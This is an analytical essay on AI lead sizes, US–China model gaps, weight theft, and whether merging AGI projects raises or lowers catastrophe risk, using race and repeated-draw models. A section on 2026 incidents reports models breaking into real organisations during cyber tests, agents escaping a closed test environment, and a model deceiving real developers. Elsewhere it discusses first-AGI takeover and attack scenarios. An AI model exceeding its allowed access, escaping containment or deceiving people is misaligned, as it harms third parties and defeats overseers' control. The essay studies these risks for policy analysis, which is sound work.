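Even enormous superiority may not be enough to control a country. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. He doubts the claim that some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage much less than the claim that the United States could build one soon enough, in today's circumstances, to justify trying.

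North Sentinel is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain by conquering it. The wars are better evidence, but they show how hard it is to govern a hostile population without unacceptable losses. A leader might settle for the much narrower aim of destroying its rival's data centers and preventing it from building more. A nuclear-armed rival could threaten to retaliate for that too, so the leader would need a way to overcome nuclear deterrence as well as better AI.

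Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. If alignment works, someone has to decide what the AGI is aligned to. By default this would be the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems it helps build. A large intelligence explosion would soon give the board a superintelligence while everyone else had something far weaker. Forethought thinks such a project might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could still choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models.

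The argument holds only if progress is very fast, stays fast for a long time, and depends little on suppliers or others outside the project. It also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up as a world government, because the company's own government has far more hard power and can monitor it or take it over. No higher authority could do this to a single government's project, but other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless they get access to the model weights. These threats would be weaker against a coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain.

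Forethought's recommendations would make a world government more likely. Forethought suggests that this possibility is a reason to prefer a government-led project to a private one, and a coalition of democracies to a single country. It argues that if a project is going to end up with this much power, the project should at least include several governments that can stop one another from turning it into an autocracy. The countries would have fixed, weighted votes and would have to renegotiate the arrangement after some years. Outsiders would get a share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. This is sensible if you think extreme concentration of power is coming anyway, but someone who thinks it is avoidable might not want to put the world's chip supply and its leading AI project under the same control.

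Forethought says it holds these implications weakly, and claims only that an intelligence explosion might be fast, sustained and concentrated enough to make a small lead decisive. The step from superintelligence to control of the physical world is the most doubtful. Automating almost the whole economy takes robots and power plants as well as software, and other countries would have some time to react while the project built them.

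### How long leads last now

Leads among released models have been short since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, 17 models then led it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. o1 replaced o1-mini, also from OpenAI, in the top place, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts every increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. And a developer may have a much better unreleased model, which would matter a great deal if it were already speeding up the developer's research.

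Estimates of China's lag range from almost nothing to about eight months. Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) reported the conclusion of a Stanford study, and CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap* gives a supporting figure. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. But that percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If the scores work like chess ratings, as Arena's usually do, the 39-point gap between the two models means people would prefer the American one about 56 percent of the time. Many of the questions people ask on Arena are probably too easy to show which model is better at difficult research.

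The gap between American and Chinese models is larger on harder tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning and put it roughly eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said China's best models lag by several months or more. He also said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If so, we may not be able to infer from the present lag how fast China could progress toward AGI if it tried. In June, officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that China had already narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected.

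Another way to estimate the lag is to look at open-weight models, since the best ones are mostly Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But 8 points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains how much the estimate depends on the method. An analyst can match the follower's model with the earlier frontier model that scored just above it or just below it, and the two choices give different lags. An analyst can also fit a smooth trend to each side and compare the trends. The blogger prefers the trends, although they can hide a sudden change.

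The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched American models from 4 months earlier on short tasks and from 7 months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the strongest closed American models. The most recent estimate, published in October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months behind.

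At the pace assumed earlier, a lag of four to eight months is a factor of two to four. That is an ordinary commercial lead, and nobody could take over the world with it. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same lag would become a factor of a thousand to a million. A typical model stays on top for seven weeks, and that lead would become a factor of about 16.

The leading American company's closest follower is currently usually another American company, a few weeks behind. If the government merged all the American companies into one project, its closest follower would be in China, and the lead would grow to several months before the new project had trained anything.

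### Copying and publication

Followers have stayed this close partly because leaders sell access to their models. A follower can ask a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks Chinese firms made much of their progress this way. Followers can also hire people who know how the leader's systems work, or read what the leader publishes.

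Followers can also help one another catch up by publishing their work. Most Chinese developers release their weights, which lets others build on them, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the USCC, thinks this has helped them stay near the frontier despite having fewer chips. Wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use, and by March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. This resembles Sytsma's feedback between deployment and technology, but here it helps the follower.

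Copying a model is not enough to erase an economic lead. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that greater efficiency doesn't give the follower as many data centers or business users as the leader. The same reasoning could favor China, which is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, and might gain an economic advantage without ever having the best model.

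Much of this copying would stop if the leader stopped selling its best models. During an intelligence explosion, it might keep them for its own research unless a rule forced it to share them. Followers would then lose access just as the lead was becoming more valuable, so the short leads of the past few years are only weak evidence that leads would stay short.

### Theft and the number of targets

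Stealing the model weights could still erase a lead of many months in a day, although the thief would need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to develop the next one. Hadshar and Davidson therefore treat security as part of the lead in their Forethought note on merging Western projects. If a country is six months ahead but has a 50 percent chance of losing its whole lead to theft, its expected lead is only three months.

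One argument for merging projects is that a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a single large project has a 50 percent chance of losing its weights, and that each of three smaller projects has a 33 percent chance. If the three risks are independent, the chance that all three projects keep their weights is about 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 30 percent. The chance that at least one loses its weights is therefore 70 percent, even though each is safer than the single project. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to reduce its risk to about 21 percent.

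The risks are probably correlated. If the three projects use the same security software, one flaw might expose them all, so they would tend to be robbed together or not at all. That lowers the chance of at least one theft from 70 percent towards 33 percent. A thief who robs the weakest of the three might also get only a model that is months behind the best one.

Hadshar and Davidson's replies to the case for merging also change the numbers. If government security cut the risk for each of the three projects to 15 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be 39 percent, lower than the single project's 50 percent in the example. And if rivals attacked the single project harder and before its defenses were ready, its risk might rise to 70 percent, making it no safer than the original three. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

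They leave open whether merging projects would make theft more or less likely overall. They expect merging to do more to stop ordinary thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and the strongest reason to try.

If a small lead is decisive, theft of the leader's model weights could make the world safer, since a rival who had them might prevent the leader from dominating everyone. If attack beats defense, theft is more worrying, and a thief doesn't need the best model to do damage. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, although months behind the frontier, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

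## Each project as another chance of a misaligned system

Three projects can be easier to steal from than one, and the same reasoning applies to alignment. If a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, every project that builds AGI adds another chance of catastrophe.

### The repeated-draws argument

In a comment on Forethought's note about merging Western projects, Aaron Scher argued that having more AGI projects adds a danger even if they don't race. He thought Hadshar and Davidson had covered the danger of racing but missed this one. He adapted Bostrom's urn so that the balls are possible AGI systems, some aligned and some misaligned, and each project that builds AGI draws one. The share of misaligned balls depends partly on how good alignment research is at the time. More projects draw more balls, which raises the chance that somebody draws a misaligned one.

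Each additional project is another chance of a misaligned system. Scher thinks such a system would do more harm than an aligned one would do good, because he believes it is easier to destroy humanity, or take control away from it, than to protect it. The extra chances wouldn't matter much if the harm and good were equal. If one project builds an aligned system and another builds a misaligned one three months later, he doesn't expect the head start to help much. Racing would make projects less careful and more eager to build another system, but ten projects that ignored one another would still be ten chances of a misaligned system.

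Let p be the chance that a project builds a misaligned system that will cause a catastrophe unless someone else stops it. If n projects have the same p and their results are independent, the chance that none of them builds such a system is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| p for each project | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
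|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

Scher uses a p of 5 percent as an example. Hadshar and Davidson's estimate of below 10 percent is for the whole world, so their p for a single project could be lower.

Three projects would together be as safe as one project with a p of 10 percent if each had a p of about 3.45 percent. Competition would therefore have to cut each project's p to about a third, which seems a lot to expect from customers and public scrutiny. But a merger could also raise p, for instance because no outside experts would be left to notice the project's mistakes. A merged project with a p of 27 percent would be no safer than three separate projects at 10 percent each.

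The gain from merging is smaller if other countries keep their own projects. Suppose there are four American and four Chinese projects, each with a 10 percent chance of producing a misaligned system. The total risk is 57 percent. Merging the American projects into one lowers it to 41 percent, a big improvement but still far above the 10 percent risk with a single project.

The number of projects might also be outside any government's control. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, thinks a very large number of people are more likely to be able to build unsafe AGI if progress depends more on better software than on computing power, or if individuals can soon afford much more computing power. If a hundred groups could build AGI and each had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a misaligned system, the total risk would be 63 percent, and merging a few American companies would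 hardly change it. Training a frontier model still takes an enormous data center, so we aren't in that situation yet.

It's also unclear whether we should count projects rather than systems. A project trains many systems, and each one capable enough to be dangerous is another chance of misalignment. One project that trains ten such systems takes as many chances as ten projects that train one each, so a merger reduces the number of chances only if the merged project trains fewer such systems than its members would have separately.

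Scher also wants the project to draw slowly. It would inspect each system carefully, use any aligned ones for alignment research, and not draw again until it was confident about the next one. If this halved the risk each time, three systems in a row would have risks of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, and the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 17 percent instead of 27. Several companies could do the same if a common rule made them wait and share what they learned. Scher expects such regulation to go badly, and adds that if it did go well, it would involve a central process for deciding who can train which models, which he would call centralization.

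Davidson replied that he and Hadshar use "centralization" to mean only that a single project does the basic training. By that definition, five companies that need a regulator's permission for each major training run are still five projects, so part of the disagreement is about words. The repeated-draws argument is a reason to limit dangerous training runs, and a strict regulator might do that as well as a merger would. The remaining dispute is whether a government could write the rules in time and make companies obey them.

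### The unilateralist's curse

Scher distinguishes his repeated-draws argument from the unilateralist's curse, which can arise when several people can each do something that affects everyone. Even if most of them correctly judge that it would be harmful, the most optimistic one may go ahead. The curse comes from differences in what people believe, whereas Scher's argument would hold even if everyone agreed.

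Suppose five projects have each built the same kind of dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If each can release the system on its own judgment, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. If they can release it only when at least three of the five think it is safe, the chance falls to 0.9 percent. A single project would make the mistake 10 percent of the time, so deciding together avoids the curse and makes five projects safer than one.

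Voting does not reduce the risk from repeated draws. Suppose all five projects agree, correctly, that each of their systems has an independent 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If they all go ahead, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 23 percent. They can lower it only by building fewer such systems or making each one safer.

### When one misaligned system does not settle the matter

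The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the risk of catastrophe only if one misaligned system is enough to cause one, whatever other systems exist. This is most plausible when attack is so much easier than defense that even many aligned systems can't stop one misaligned system. The number of projects has a very different effect under other conditions.

If a small lead is decisive, the first project to build AGI might determine what happens to everyone else. Another reader of Forethought's note argued that if the gap between human and superhuman AI is small, the number of projects close to AGI doesn't matter, only "the quality of the one that gets there first". The risk is then the first project's p, so if every project has a p of 10 percent, the risk is 10 percent whether there are two projects or fifty.

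The number of projects could still matter indirectly if some are more careful than others. Suppose p is 5 percent for a careful project and 20 percent for a careless one, and the careless one has a 70 percent chance of finishing first because it skips safety tests. Although only one system ever gets to act, adding the careless project raises the total risk from 5 percent to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 15.5 percent.

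The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of when the first power-seeking AGI wins. They assume it will try to disable any later one that could threaten its plans. It succeeds if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second system needs to prepare a defense. In one of their examples, the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defense about 3, and the first system almost always wins. In another, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense 3, and the first system wins only about 0.3 percent of the time. A defense can therefore take much less time than an attack and still fail, because the defender starts later.

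The model's assumption that the first AGI will attack makes sense for a misaligned system that wants power. But an aligned one might not attack, because its developers might refuse to sabotage other companies or bomb another country's data centers. The other projects would then be free to build their own AGIs, any of which could be misaligned. If attack is also easier than defense, the total risk goes back to 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that at least one of the n projects builds a misaligned system. A decisive lead keeps the risk down to the first project's p only if an aligned winner stops the others from building dangerous systems or can protect everyone from them.

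More projects help if one aligned system can protect everyone. A catastrophe then happens only if all the projects fail. If each of n projects has an independent chance p of failing, the chance that they all fail is p^n. With three projects and a p of 10 percent, that is one in a thousand. The assumption that one aligned system can protect everyone is realistic only if defense is easy in every domain where an attack could be fatal.

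With p at 10 percent, the three cases compare as follows:

| Condition | 1 project | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| The first arrival decides | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One aligned system protects everyone | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The truth may well lie between these cases, in which case adding projects can increase the risk up to some point and then greatly reduce it. Suppose that all projects are the same size and that containing one misaligned project takes three aligned ones working together. Two projects have a total risk of 19 percent and three have a risk of 27 percent, because there are never enough aligned projects to contain a misaligned one. With four, three can contain the other, so a catastrophe happens only if at least two are misaligned, and the risk drops to 5 percent. Real projects differ in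 size and might not cooperate, so four isn't necessarily the right number.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one, even if most would be misaligned. In their example, only a tenth of AGIs are aligned, so a single winner would have a 10 percent chance of being aligned, while a large population would almost certainly include some aligned systems. They think humanity might survive as part of a coalition, as small states do, but acknowledge that people could also become casualties in a long war between AI systems.

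Their preference depends on defense being very easy, or on misaligned systems having some reason to bargain with us. If aligned systems have a tenth of the resources and all the others attack, the aligned ones can hold out only if defense takes at most a ninth of the resources that attack does. More projects add little risk for someone already pessimistic about alignment. When p is 90 percent and one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, going from one project to three raises the risk from 90 percent to 99.9 percent. But someone who believed p was 90 percent should want nobody to build AGI until it was much lower, an option that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein deliberately leave out of their models.

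### Projects that fail together

All of these figures assume that projects fail independently of one another. But the projects use similar training methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so a technique that fails at one project may fail at all of them.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that half the time the projects all succeed or fail together, and half the time their results are independent. If p is 10 percent and one misaligned system is enough, three projects have a total risk of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 27.1, or about 19 percent. If one aligned system protects everyone, the risk is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 5 percent.

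Correlation therefore weakens both arguments, but it weakens the argument for having many projects far more. The harm from going from one project to three falls from 17 percentage points to about 8.5. The benefit when one aligned system is enough also falls by about half in percentage points, but the remaining risk is fifty times larger than it would be without correlation. Adding more projects doesn't help, because even fifty would leave a risk of 5 percent.

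Someone who gives p as 10 percent may not have said how correlated the failures are. They might mean a 10 percent chance that present methods don't work for anybody, in which case the number of projects doesn't matter. Or they might mean that the methods work when applied carefully, but each project has a 10 percent chance of making a serious mistake. The repeated-draws argument is strong only if they mean something like the second.

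### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about shared causes

Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how often developers fail for the same reason. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each broken into outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. All were working in test environments run by the same contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Developers turn off a model's safeguards for such tests to see what it can do without them.

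Google turned out to be the fourth. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considers the breaches at all four companies a single issue. Its spokesperson had earlier called the first three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson wouldn't say whether any other clients had the same problem.

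If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of an incident like this, the chance of all four having one would be 1 in 10,000. A common cause is the better explanation, and here we know the cause. The Next Web (2026) describes the contractor as "a single point of failure" in how developers test frontier models. The mistake also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into discovered them until late July.

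These incidents are better evidence of correlated containment failures than of correlated misalignment. The testers had asked the models to hack something and, in Anthropic's case, had told the models they had no internet access. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional has made a dangerous mistake, but it isn't necessarily pursuing goals of its own. Containment also affects p, though, because a misaligned system is less dangerous if it can't get out.

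The models may also have behaved differently once they were online. Google told the Guardian that its model stopped in all three of its cases, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. One of Anthropic's models, however, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. If Google's account is accurate, one shared mistake led to quite different outcomes, which would suggest that the models' behavior is less correlated than their testing. But this is weak evidence, because the tasks differed and Google was describing its own model.

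Other incidents had separate causes. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Record distinguishes this incident from Irregular's mistake because the agents got past controls meant to contain them, although some coverage blamed the contractor for both. The Record also describes a test by Britain's AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, this time with permission to use the internet, deceived real software developers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorized actions during security evaluations.

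It's worrying that models from different companies went too far in tests with different flaws. A plausible shared cause is that developers train agents to keep trying until they complete a task, and reward them when they do. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, emphasizes that the models looked for other routes when something blocked them. A few incidents from tests designed to elicit hacking make complete independence hard to believe, but they aren't enough to estimate a correlation, so we can't tell from them whether half is a good guess.

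Sharing a contractor also doesn't make anyone safer. The calculation above holds p fixed and changes only how often failures coincide, but a mistake that affects every developer usually also raises p for each of them. Developers could reduce this danger by using several testers with different methods. This would be harder for a merged project if it also merged its testing, though it could still hire two contractors.

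### Whether one good project can help the rest

In the discussion under Forethought's note, Hadshar replied to Scher that more projects also means more attempts at alignment. She didn't think it was obvious that going from one project to two or three would be bad on balance. She was also more worried about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one that faces powerful aligned systems.

Davidson also argued that one responsible project could change the situation for all the others, even without fighting anybody. It might find and share an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable. It might produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Or it might show that a company can develop AGI safely and still make money, which would leave the others without an excuse. He thought convincing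 evidence of misalignment would be less likely to appear if only one of the top five companies, chosen at random, stayed open.

Scher agreed that one good project might save the rest but didn't think it was very likely without centralization. A working alignment method could be a valuable trade secret, and companies would have to give it to their competitors. He had seen companies share little safety research that was relevant to products, and he didn't want the future to depend on their starting to. He estimated how likely each of Davidson's three achievements would be to meaningfully change the risk if it happened: about 75 percent for a shared solution, 30 percent for experimental evidence and 20 percent for a set of safe and profitable practices.

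Scher also wondered what would follow from evidence of misalignment. A government might stop companies from training more capable systems, which he would again call centralization. Or the evidence might persuade the leaders of the top projects, which could give them one to three years before others caught up. He expected the evidence to be unclear and controversial. Davidson replied that strong evidence would change the attitudes of technical staff, executives and regulators, and that researchers could then run experiments to find the cause of the misalignment. Scher said this had made him somewhat more optimistic.

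They also disagreed about whether a company could profit from proving that its system is aligned. Scher thought that fewer than 500 people could check such a proof, and perhaps nobody could. He compared the likely effect on sales to the small effect of labels for environmentally and socially responsible products. Davidson thought customers would care much more about alignment, since they would benefit from it themselves, and that most people could rely on a regulator or a public testing institute to check the proof. Davidson seems right that customers don't need to understand the proof. But misalignment may not show in everyday work, so customers might not notice the benefit of an aligned system.

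The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Evidence from one project influenced people at another. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Amodei, who runs a rival company, used it to argue for a slower pace and more cooperation. Irregular said it would write a paper on how to contain models during cybersecurity tests, which every developer could use. But it took seven weeks for all four developers' cases to become public. Google hadn't disclosed its own because it saw no damage to the companies involved, and the news came out through the Wall Street Journal. If companies are slow to disclose a contractor's mistake, they may be even slower to share a breakthrough.

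Suppose again that p is 10 percent and that the projects' results are independent. With three projects, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all of them fail and a 27 percent chance that only some do. In these mixed cases, the aligned projects might prevent a catastrophe, either by sharing their methods in time or by stopping the misaligned system afterwards. If they succeed in more than 63 percent of mixed cases, three projects are safer than one. The threshold is 50 percent for two projects and 76 percent for five. Scher presumably expects a lower success rate than needed, and Davidson a higher one.

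Davidson predicted that the world would be better off with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of having solved it. If a project that hasn't solved alignment always causes a catastrophe unless another project prevents it, the single project has a 60 percent chance of causing one. The five projects are safer if the two successful ones have more than a 40 percent chance of stopping the other three. They might manage this while the misaligned systems are still weak enough to shut down, but it would be much harder if all five projects built superhuman systems within a few weeks of one another.

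Davidson accepted much of this. He thought that for the next few years one good project would help the rest far more often than one bad project would ruin everything. But he conceded that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman, because a misaligned system might then be able to design world-ending weapons. Scher disagreed with him even about the next few years.

In a later comment, Scher gave a reason to expect the reversal. He thinks that superintelligent systems could produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies, and that aligned systems will fail to defend against at least one of them. The arithmetic is the same as for projects. If there are five such technologies and aligned systems have a 90 percent chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets through is 41 percent. This again assumes independence, but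 some defenses, such as clean indoor air, would work against several threats at once.

If Davidson is right about the reversal, the best number of projects falls as AI improves. Several projects would be useful now, while they can learn from one another's failures, but there should be fewer by the time AI is superhuman, because each is another chance for someone to build a misaligned system. A government would have trouble timing a merger, because it would have to combine the companies before it knew that the balance had changed. Regulators could tighten rules on dangerous training runs in stages as systems became more capable, and relax them if defense turned out to be easier than Scher expects.

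## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety

In the repeated-draws argument, p, each project's chance of building a misaligned system, is the same however many projects there are. But projects may change how fast they move and how many precautions they take when they have more rivals. If so, the number of projects matters even when only the first AGI counts.

### A race that a careless team can win

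*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) gives the simplest model of how the number of rivals changes speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these odds, because only the first AI matters.

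A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, so when μ is large, a capable team can usually win without taking risks.

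Suppose two teams don't know how capable either of them is. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Neither team has a reason to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(2e). If μ and e are both 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

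With n teams, each wins only 1/n of the time, so a team's expected loss from skimping on safety is ε/n, while the gain stays the same. The resulting safety level is s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent with three teams and 80 percent with five. So even if the first project to build AGI decides everything, having more projects can increase the danger, because the winner will have been less careful.

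Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but adding a third team raises the risk to 33 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

In the model, information also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, both teams take full precautions if neither knows anything about capabilities. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to have a chance of winning. If both know everything, it is 42 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Real developers are probably closest to the last case because they publish benchmark scores for every major model, though they know much less about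 one another's unreleased systems.

Adding teams can lower the risk in only one situation, when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, but with μ at 1 the same change raises it from 56 percent to 72 percent. This is a weak argument for more projects, because it applies only when the risk is already low.

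### Dividing the same chips among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If one firm owns all of an industry's chips, moving a chip from safety to speed only gets it AGI sooner. If five firms own a fifth each, a firm that moves a chip to speed also takes some of the chance of winning from the other four, which benefits that firm but not the industry as a whole. This comparison is close to the choice a government faces over a merger, because merging companies wouldn't immediately change their total number of chips.

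When enough firms are in the market, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. According to Dziuda, in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), this is because a firm outside the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose the winner gains 100 from success and other firms gain nothing, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Even a firm that is certain to build AGI first then expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −120, while a firm that joins and wins half the time expects −90. Joining is still the better choice if the extra competition raises the chance of catastrophe to 48 percent.

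A firm in this position has a selfish reason to want a common rule. That would explain why a company might spend billions on AGI while asking the government to restrain it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express column on Amodei's proposals, cites an older explanation from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Both motives could be present, and the content of the proposed rule is better evidence of motive than the request. A limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the companies asking for it, while expensive licenses would mainly keep out new ones.

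Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources lower the risk when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety without giving up as much speed. Above the critical number of firms, where AGI has negative expected value, more resources raise the risk. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry with two firms and reduce it in one with twenty. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. That would be sensible policy if we knew the critical number, but nobody knows whether today's handful of American developers is above or below it.

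### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of adding a competitor. He models the period between a system that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate of catastrophe if none has happened yet, rises as systems become more capable and as they improve faster. It falls as researchers learn more about safety.

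If a lab slows down, researchers have more time to learn before its systems become very dangerous, but the world is also exposed to existing systems for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in total hazard over the whole period from one more month of delay. In his main calibration, V is higher when labs are moving fast, so the first months of slowing down reduce the hazard most.

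How fast a lab moves depends on four other quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a lab's payoff loses for each month it has to wait.
- κ is how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- π is the share of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner. The labs keep the rest whoever wins.

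Suppose all the labs are level and one considers arriving a month earlier. Its own systems account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the total hazard rises by V/N. In return, the lab gains r from being paid sooner. It also becomes more likely to win the prize, which raises its expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N. The fraction (N − 1)/N appears because a lab that is level with its rivals already has a 1/N chance of winning, and it can only take the rest from them. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains:

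V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs speed up or slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change. The labs also jointly bear the whole hazard, so the condition is V = r. In Gan's calibration, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, and three racing labs stop delaying where V is 8.3 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the same labs would require if they acted together.

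| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The other figures follow from these choices. If he assumes 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10 percent. At that level his explanation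 of the race changes, because labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even if a head start didn't help them win.

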